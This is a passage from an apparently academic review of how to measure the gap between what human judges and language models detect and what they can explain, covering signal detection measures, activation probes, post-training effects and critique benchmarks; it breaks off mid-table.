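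The regression can also assume the wrong kind of rule. Newell and Shanks take an example from Harries, Evans and Dennis of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because the two go together in real patients. With imaginary patients whose cues are independent, she may respond to excess weight in some cases and to blood pressure in others. The regression then gives each sign a moderate weight, while she truthfully rates both as very important. Consistent with this, Reilly and Doherty found closer agreement between stated and captured weights when they kept the natural correlations among the cues. But a fault in the model probably does not fully explain the doctors' mismatch, because Harries tested whether linear modeling had produced it in her data and rejected the idea.

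### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, addressed the problem of the wrong model and the problem of the observer in the same experiments. Across five studies of 1,144 Americans, 723 people made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The choosers knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

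Afterward they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how far each one matched what they had done:

- deciding on a single attribute;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all;
- noting which option is better on each attribute and ignoring by how much.

Morris and colleagues then fitted several models to each person's choices, one for a full weighted sum and others for combinations of the shortcuts. The full weighted sum best described only about 40% of participants. Earlier studies of such choices had assumed it described everyone, so they may have compared many people's reports with a policy those people never followed.

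The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. These correlations can overstate insight when people rely on a single attribute, which is easy to report, as about half of the participants in the home studies did. Excluding such participants lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. On a scale from −1 to 1, stated and fitted weights differed on average by only 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21.

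People were less accurate about their use of shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how introspective people thought they were, explained the differences.

Specialists had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation for the weights averaged 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three of them made.

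The strongest evidence comes from observers who each saw all of one person's choices from the first home study or the film study and then reported that person's weights and shortcuts. They were harder to beat than Nisbett and Bellows's observers, who had known only a summary of the situation. The new observers could also earn a bonus for accuracy, unlike the choosers. Even so, the choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

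This control rules out two explanations of the choosers' advantage. The choosers can't have gained it by watching their own behavior and inferring a policy, because the observers saw the same behavior. It also can't have come from common beliefs about what people want in a home, because the observers drew on those too. But the observers reached 0.63 without any access to the chooser's mind, so much of the accuracy in the home study was possible without it.

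The control doesn't rule out other kinds of private knowledge. Someone may know from past experience that she hates small homes and report this without observing anything about her latest choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in background did no better than others. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most likely explanation but say they haven't proved it.

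Experts judging facts may not do as well. A person choosing a home decides for herself what matters, so she can settle on a rule such as "mostly size", follow it, and later recall it. A doctor estimating risk has to match the facts, and her training supplies a long list of factors that ought to matter, which people judging films are not taught. She may cite those factors because they are plausible, even if they didn't influence her estimate, which is the error Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

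The experiments may also have made insight easier. Morris and colleagues note that repeated, low-stakes choices with many attributes may push people toward simple rules, and that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't listed in a table. Listing the attributes can't explain the whole difference, though, because the family doctors also judged over a hundred cases described by a fixed list of cues.

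### What a low match can mean

When stated and captured weights disagree, there are at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks insight | A doctor cites a risk factor because textbooks do | Compare her account with that of an observer who has seen her decisions |
| The judgments are inconsistent | A doctor treats the same patient differently on different days | Repeat some cases |
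| The decision model is wrong | A buyer looks at one attribute, and the researcher fits a weighted sum of nine | Fit several models to each person |
| The cues differ from the attributes the judge has in mind | A reader values "factual" answers, and the researcher counts the numbers in them | Measure the attribute as people perceive it |

Research on how people rate AI responses shows how much the choice of cues can matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important seven attributes of an AI response, such as factuality and safety, were to them. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, with up to four models answering the same prompt. If people know what they value, those who said factuality was very important to them should reward it more than others do.

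Whether people rewarded the attributes they said they prioritized depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those attributes. When the measures were simple properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality, stated priorities had no average effect on what people rewarded (0.00 rating points). When the measures were other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the average effect was 0.85 points. Most of the text measures were poor ones. The one for factuality, for example, had almost no relation to how factual people found a response. A researcher who had used only the text measures might have concluded that people lack insight into their own preferences.

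The contrast could also arise because opinions averaged over many people contain less noise than a single text measure, or because models that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on all of them. But the effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with opinions about a different attribute, so a general liking for good models can't explain it. The effect was small on a 100-point scale, and knowing people's stated priorities did not help predict which of two responses they would prefer.

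Inconsistency limits what researchers can learn about individuals from these data. Each person rated about 21 responses, compared with the 100 choices in the home and film studies. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets correlated at only 0.02. Their simulations gave similarly low correlations even when they included lasting differences between people. When the estimated weights are this unstable, a person with perfect self-insight would appear to have almost none.

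People told the researchers more when they talked about something concrete. Response length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured, but the opening survey never mentioned it. Some participants brought it up themselves in written comments. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this difference.

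## Measuring what a model can tell apart

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can hide a model's ability to tell good items from bad. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a proposed conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes, it follows" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. But in 89% of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, it leaned more strongly toward yes on the valid one.

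### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy mixes a judge's sensitivity with its response bias, a leaning toward one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the judge answers "faulty" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the evidence from faulty items and the evidence from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold and measures response bias.

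Both follow from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the judge calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it calls faulty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the judge is biased against saying "faulty".

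Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1.5 and see equal numbers of faulty and sound items. The unbiased judge, with a c of 0, catches 77% of the faults and wrongly rejects 23% of the sound items, for an accuracy of 77%. The cautious judge, with a c of 1.5, catches 23% of the faults and rejects 1% of the sound items, for an accuracy of 61%. The two judges are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, even though the cautious judge is much less accurate.

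Alpaca-13B rejected 28% of summaries with a swapped pronoun and 20% of sound ones, which by the same formulas gives a d′ of only about 0.26.

Larger models also have strong biases. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written the AI messages, but none of the four models labeled more than 16% of those messages as AI. The models differed more in their confidence ratings. Across random pairs of one AI message and one human message, Opus rated the AI message as more AI-like 69 to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 20 to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

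### From probabilities to d′

When a model gives every item the same verdict, its hits and false alarms can't reveal its sensitivity, but the probabilities behind the verdicts can. With open models, Laubrock scored them in five steps, which work for any pair of verdicts:

1. Ask for a one-word verdict and record log P("faulty") − log P("sound"). A difference of 2.3 means that the model gives "faulty" ten times the probability of "sound".
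2. Add up the spellings of each answer, such as those with and without a leading space, and check that the two answers together take a fair share of the probability. Laubrock kept conditions below 30% out of the statistical tests.
3. Ask again with the two options in the opposite order, and average the two differences. This matters a lot for some models: OLMo 2's base model called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none of them with the other.
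4. Pair every faulty item with every sound one and count how often the faulty item has the higher score. This share is the AUC, short for "area under the curve".
5. Convert the AUC to sensitivity with d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

For example, suppose three faulty items score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three sound ones score 0.9, −0.8 and −1.5. The faulty item scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is .78. If we subtract 5 from every score, the model will classify every item as sound, but the AUC will still be .78.

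The √2 comes from comparing two items at once. If the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are d′ apart, the difference between a random faulty score and a random sound one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. Solving for d′ gives the formula. An AUC of .80 gives z = 0.84 and d′ ≈ 1.19, and an AUC of .92 gives z = 1.41 and d′ ≈ 1.99. A perfect AUC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock capped d′ at a value that depends on the number of items, such as 4.54 for 748 pairs.

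An AUC below .50 gives a negative d′, which means the model tends to give sound items higher "faulty" scores than faulty items. Response bias can't cause this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Confusion about the answer labels can reverse that order. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the AUC of Qwen3-4B fell to .03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of sound and faulty items backward.

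If bias is the only problem, a new threshold fixes it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of their 30 types of logic problem and tested it on the type left out, repeating this for each type. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised it to 81%, mostly by moving the scores back to the middle without changing their order much.

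The formula for d′ from hits and false alarms assumes that scores are equally spread in both classes. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) studied how well three models' probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. The AUC doesn't require equal spread, so it is safer to report.

The other caution is that these probabilities come from a model that answers immediately. Qwen3-0.6B reached 90% after extended reasoning, compared with the 81% it could reach with a better threshold on its immediate answers. For a model that normally reasons before it answers, an immediate score may therefore understate what it can detect.

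### Training and checking a probe

The activations may contain information that is absent even from the graded verdicts. To look for it, a researcher runs each text through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one position, often the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. The researcher then trains a probe, usually a logistic regression, to predict the correct label from these activations. The probe's scores on new texts give an AUC and a d′ that the researcher can compare directly with those of the model's answers.

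A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to detect, so it needs several checks. One is to hold out whole groups of related items. Many of Laubrock's AI texts covered the same topic as a particular human text, so a probe that had seen one could benefit from recognizing the topic of the other. Laubrock always kept such related texts together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden concept a fine-tuned model carried, but activations from the same model version could appear in both training and test data. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have partly recognized the versions.

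Choosing a layer requires similar care, because the best of several dozen layers will score well partly by luck. Laubrock compared models at a fixed depth, two-thirds of the way through, and Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training data.

Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probes. Laubrock's probes then fell to chance level, an AUC of .50, so they had not simply memorized the training texts.

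Training a classifier on word counts from the raw text tests whether the probe needs the model at all, which shuffling can't show. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) with AUCs of .90 to .98. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, because the models' wrong answers were often fragments.

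Removing part of the input is a sharper test. Without the premises, nobody can know whether a conclusion follows from them, yet the probe of Villuri and colleagues still reached an AUC of .82, compared with .96 when the model saw the premises. Much of what the probe had picked up was how plausible the conclusion sounded. Some invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped the roles of two things. On these, the AUC was .59 without the premises and .92 with them, so here the probe had found something closer to a judgment of logic.

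A probe may also learn to do the task on its own. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct results of arithmetic problems with over 90% accuracy. But the activations also encoded the original numbers almost perfectly, so the probes might have learned to calculate the results from them. According to the paper, it is more likely that the probes were cleaning up a noisy result already present in the activations.

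A probe that passes all these checks shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction in the activations identified the concept well, but adding that direction to the activations pushed the model's behavior the opposite way. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe reliably separated prompts from two sources, but its scores on individual prompts only weakly predicted the models' responses.

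### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock compared probes with models' answers on whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, where the truth is known. The study used six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

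The probes separated the classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Word counts did at least as well, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of .99 or more on the other two sets. The probes had therefore found ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, which any reader could in principle use.

The models' answers hardly reflected these differences. The table gives the d′ of the answers before and after post-training, using the same prompt for both versions.

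| Model | Short chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

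Many of these values are negative, so the models often ordered the texts the wrong way round, leaning more toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. In 23 of the 36 conditions, this barely showed in the answers, because the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The average was similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt, at −0.29 across three wordings, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every wording. OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and on the textbook summaries both had lost their sensitivity by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

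Laubrock applied the lens model equation to the chats, with 34 text properties as cues, to find out which cues the answers followed. Matching (G) averaged 0.81 among human judges, but it was −0.49 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus after supervised fine-tuning. These models weighted the cues largely backward. They treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in these chats had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. OLMo 2 was the exception, with a G of 0.37 after fine-tuning.

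Laubrock suggests that the models may associate AI writing with stiff, formal prose, which is an outdated stereotype, though the data can't show whether this is true. Post-training isn't the only source of the problem, since Qwen3's base model already had a G of −0.53. The cues that distinguish AI writing also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, they too got the order wrong, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. A judge that relies on the same cues for every kind of text could therefore do well on newspapers and worse than chance on chats.

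### When post-training repairs the answers

Negated statements gave the opposite result. Every base model represented whether they were true, but only some used this information in their answers. Laubrock tested 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before post-training, the answers had a d′ of −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. Afterward, Apertus reached the maximum of 4.54 and OLMo 2 reached 3.10. Both Gemma models also improved, although their base versions rarely gave either answer word. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already made no errors, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after post-training.

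The base models that failed probably ignored the "not". A probe that Laubrock trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones in both Apertus and OLMo 2. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match.

Laubrock then copied activations between versions of a model. This tests whether the model uses information more directly than a probe does, because copying activations can change the answer. In the Apertus base model, the answers were completely repaired by replacing the activations for the text after the statement with those from the fine-tuned version, halfway through the network. Replacing the activations for the statement itself at that depth had no effect. In OLMo 2, replacing the statement's activations a few layers earlier produced most of the repair. So fine-tuning mainly changed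 the readout in Apertus, but in OLMo 2 it also changed how the model represents a negated statement.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the same kind of training repairs one judgment and damages another. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that fine-tuning improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgment. The search can't establish the cause, so Laubrock also ran an experiment.

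### Two thousand labeled judgments

The experiment fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgments about the authorship of German news texts, with correct labels, random labels, or labels that marked the more formal texts as AI-written. Another version was trained to judge the topic of the same texts. The table shows the d′ of the authorship answers after training, averaged over three training runs.

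| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Short chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic instead of authorship | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook summaries, including texts by AI models that had written none of the training examples, but it lowered accuracy on chats to below chance. Probes on the chats did about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model, so the information was still present in the model.

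The answers on the chats were wrong in a predictable way. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and applied it to each chat message. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and of .04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier based on word counts from the same news texts had a weaker correlation of .32. Fine-tuning had evidently tied the answers to a signal already present in the base model, so they were wrong where that signal was misleading.

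This is good evidence that a small set of labels can determine how a model reads out what it represents. It doesn't explain the original decline, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. The experiment also used a single model and a lighter fine-tuning method that left most of the weights unchanged.

### What counts as detection

These results show that we must define what "the model detects a fault" means. On the newspaper segments, the post-trained Qwen3's answers had a d′ of −1.01, while the probes had a median d′ of 2.66. If we measure detection by the model's own verdict, Qwen3 detected nothing, so its critique can't omit a fault it detected. If we use the probe's score instead, Qwen3 detected a great deal, and nearly all of it counts towards the gap between what the model detects and what it explains.

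How the researcher reads the model's verdict matters almost as much. On Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B's printed answers had an AUC of .50, its probabilities .89 and a probe .96, so most of the apparent gap between the answers and the probe was response bias. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the probabilities was only .008. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified what a request requires 94% of the time, while the model's stated classifications were right 68% of the time. That difference includes any bias in the stated answers.

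The gap can be larger for facts recalled from memory. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, using either a probe or the best of three scores based on the models' probabilities. The probe did 40% better on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two correct answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs to rank. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling the answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

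The model's own graded verdict is a better baseline than a probe for measuring the gap between discrimination and critique, because the model produces the verdict itself, as it does the critique. A probe learns from labels supplied by the researcher, and when word counts do just as well, its success is weak evidence of what the model detected. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe had a d′ of 4.54 on negated statements, while the model's answers had a d′ of 0.80. Measuring the model's critiques against the probe would count a loss that occurred before the verdict as a failure of critique. The probe's score is still worth reporting separately, especially to a developer who could monitor the activations directly.

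## Measuring what a model can put into a critique

A verdict is either right or wrong, but a critique can be true, false, trivial or irrelevant, so there is no obvious way to calculate the gap between them. Saunders and colleagues got around this in 2022 by using both verdicts and critiques to pick the best of several answers, then measuring both on the same scale by the quality of the answers picked.

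### Picking answers by score and by critique

They fine-tuned five models of differing ability to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Each model also learned to say whether a summary had a flaw and to describe a flaw in words. Because one model did all these jobs, any mistake it could recognize when giving a verdict should also have been available to it when writing a critique. They then measured three quantities for each model:

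- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality of the best of N answers to the same question, as ranked by the model's own flaw score. This score is the model's probability of saying "yes, there is a flaw", as a share of its probability of saying yes or no.
- C, for critique, is the quality of the best of N answers when the model writes a critique of each one and a person checks the critiques. An answer ranks low if its critique is valid and severe.

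The CD gap is D minus C. In the main experiments, N was 2.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and draws two answers to each. Both answers will be right 36% of the time, both will be wrong 16% of the time, and the remaining 48% of pairs will be mixed. The choice matters only in the mixed pairs. If the flaw score picks the right answer in 80% of them, and critiques pick it in 65%, then:

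D = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 74.4%

C = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.65 = 67.2%

The CD gap is 7.2 points. Perfect choices would reach 84%, and random choices would give 60%, which is G.

The 7.2-point gap is the 15-point difference in choosing multiplied by the share of mixed pairs. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, only 18% of pairs are mixed, so the same 15-point difference produces a gap of 2.7 points. The gap can therefore shrink as models improve, even if their critiques fall just as far short of their verdicts.

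Comparing answers to the same question has an advantage over plain accuracy. A model could get many verdicts right just by recognizing hard questions and calling every answer to them flawed, but this wouldn't help it compare two answers to the same question.

Saunders and colleagues also used tasks in which a program can check both the answers and the critiques. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. RACE is a set of reading comprehension questions.

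| Task | What a critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Any valid flaw | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

For summarization, the gap between the models' verdicts and their critiques was about the same in all five models, even though people found the larger models' critiques more helpful. On most of the tasks checked by a program, the gap may have narrowed with model size, though some of that could be because mixed pairs became rarer. On RACE, the gap widened with model size.

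### What distorts the gap

Saunders and colleagues suspect that a negative gap, where a model seems to explain faults it can't detect, comes from the checker. A model with no idea whether a sum is right can still pick a digit at random and propose another value. The checker discards a bad guess without penalizing the model, but a good guess shows the checker that the sum is wrong. The checker's ability to verify guesses therefore helps critiques but not the flaw score. Saunders and colleagues consider this a real advantage of having a person in the loop, but it means that C measures more than what the model knew.

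One remedy is to replace the human check with the model's own rating of how helpful its critique is. On summaries, this worked about as well as the human check. Saunders and colleagues expected it to turn the negative gaps positive on the other tasks but did not test this. A negative gap could also be real, since writing a critique may help a model work out whether the answer is flawed.

For summarization, searching through more critiques did not close the gap. People who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than people who saw one, but still seemed to fall short of the flaw score. In a separate test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, using either its flaw score or its rating of the best critique it could find. Drawing more critiques helped at first, but the results leveled off below the flaw score. I find this result more convincing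 because the authors knew which summaries were misleading and no human checker took part. However, the ratings may have favored nitpicks over serious flaws, which would make the critique results worse.

D can also be too high, because the flaw score may respond to an author's writing style rather than to a flaw. In the best-of-two test, both summaries came from the same model, so any stylistic clue would have to be one the model had picked up from a particular labeler. Saunders and colleagues expect the CD gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks partly because such clues exist there but not in a wrong sum.

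For summaries, the only ground truth was the judgment of human labelers. Labelers found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they saw model-written critiques. When two labelers compared the same pair of summaries, or the same pair of critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time. Random labeling mistakes mostly add noise. Flaws that nearly all labelers overlook do more damage, because the model is then marked wrong for correctly detecting them.

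The paper also warns that the gap "could remain large after much effort using assistance", because a model may be unable to put some problems into words.

### A simpler measure for known flaws

When researchers know exactly what is wrong with each item, they can count how many flaws a model flags and how many it names, instead of picking answers. Suppose a model flags 84 of 100 flawed items and names the real flaw in 55 of them. The gap appears to be 29 points. But if the model also flags 20 of 100 sound items, some of its 84 correct flags were probably correct by chance.

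The usual correction assumes that the model truly detects a share p of the flaws and guesses on the rest, saying "flawed" as often as it does for sound items. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate:

H = p + (1 − p)·F, so p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Here p is (0.84 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.80. The model detected about 80 flaws and flagged 4 of the other 20 by luck, so the gap is about 25 points.

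The correction assumes that detection is all or nothing and that every false alarm is a guess. The d′ measure assumes that evidence comes in degrees, so the two can give different results. The correction formula also understates what the model detected if some "sound" items have real flaws that the labelers missed, because those items make F too high.

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides data for trying this. Mittal and Arike started with 450 math solutions in which human checkers had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. Three judge models read each solution and gave the number of the first bad step or reported that there was none. The last column of the table shows their results after the guessing correction.

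| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Intact solutions flagged | Exact step named | Raw gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 31.7 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% | 32.6 | 21.3 |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% | 26.2 | 22.3 |

The correction removes a third or more of the gap for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but much less for o4-mini, which raised fewer false alarms. As a result, o4-mini goes from the smallest gap to the largest. A ranking by raw gap therefore partly reflects how readily each judge reports problems.

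The corrected figures are still rough. When a judge flags half of all sound solutions, it is probably reacting to something in them, such as a skipped step, rather than flagging at random. Requiring the exact step is also strict, since a judge that flagged an altered solution named a step within one of the real error about three-quarters of the time. When it named the wrong step, that step tended to come before the error. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. The test is lenient in another way, because a judge can give the right step number for the wrong reason.

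### A critique alone does not prove detection

The guessing correction is undefined for a model that criticizes everything, because H and F are both 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models short research claims about customer retention, marketing returns and disease prevalence, some of which contained impossible statistics. One claim reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, about 50 to 60 times too narrow. When the prompt asked for a statistical review, all six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones.

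Pradhan and Goley therefore counted how often a review of a flawed claim named its specific flaw. All six models identified the narrow interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five identified an implausibly high correlation in 75 to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. Another claim reported a p-value smaller than its statistical test could produce, and no model identified this in more than 23% of reviews. Counting only whether a model wrote a critique would have given every model a perfect score on all three claims.

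Even naming the right flaw is weak evidence if the model would have made the same complaint about a sound item. A reviewer who always objects that the interval is too narrow would get a perfect score on the customer retention claims. Testing each flawed item alongside a sound twin, with the same scoring rule for both, shows whether the model does this.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested models on pairs of medical notes that differ by one sentence. For example, one note might name the right bacterium and the other the wrong one. Models read each note separately, quoted their evidence and said whether the note contained an error. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 open models did worse than that.

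The models' quotations looked much better than their verdicts. On one English test set, in pairs where a model had flagged both notes, the models quoted the erroneous sentence from the bad note 70% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of these pairs, they also quoted the corresponding correct sentence from the good note as evidence of an error. A reader who saw only the bad notes would have credited the models with finding the mistake. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the models may simply have been picking the sentence that contained the diagnosis. GPT-5 mini judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs on this test set, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

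The opposite problem occurs when a model can name a flaw on request but doesn't raise it during another task. Pradhan and Goley also put their claims into a simulated workplace chat in which four sources disagreed, and asked the models for an overall estimate. Impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. In the customer retention chats, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval only 12 to 29% of the time, and they still endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of those cases. When told to check the statistics, some models trusted the impossible numbers less, but they also trusted valid numbers less. Critiques written on request may therefore overstate what a model will tell a user unprompted.

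### Deciding whether a critique names the flaw

Most of these measurements need a judge, usually another model, to decide whether a critique identifies the real flaw. An easier rule, counting a critique as good whenever its verdict is right, always makes the measured gap between verdicts and critiques zero. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for using this rule.

Similarity to human critiques is no better as a measure. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques of 1,227 photographs with critiques from an online forum. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, every model's critiques resembled the human ones more than the human ones resembled each other. But asking for shorter critiques raised the scores, and withholding the photograph barely changed them, so a high score doesn't show that the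 model detected a fault in the photograph.

Checking that the critique supports the verdict does not help either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, about 66% of the explanations for wrong verdicts supported the judge's wrong choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations matched its verdicts most often, but Claude Sonnet 4's covered more of the reasons people gave.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The grading model first summarizes the known error in one sentence, such as a missing condition or a cited theorem that doesn't exist. It then accepts a reported error only if the report identifies the same defect. A remark that the proof "lacks rigor" would fail, even if it pointed to the right paragraph. This rule fits the definition of a critique as something specific enough to check, but it requires an expert's account of every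 error.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent comparison of verdicts and critiques is *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 888 model-written proofs, mostly of university-level theorems, and had experts mark the errors. They kept proofs that looked plausible and on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts. Eleven models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. A grading model compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

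On average, the share of invalid proofs that the models rejected was 12.3 percentage points higher than the share they rejected for the right reasons. The table shows five of the models, again with the guessing correction applied in the last column.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Raw gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) |
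|---|---|---|---|---|---|
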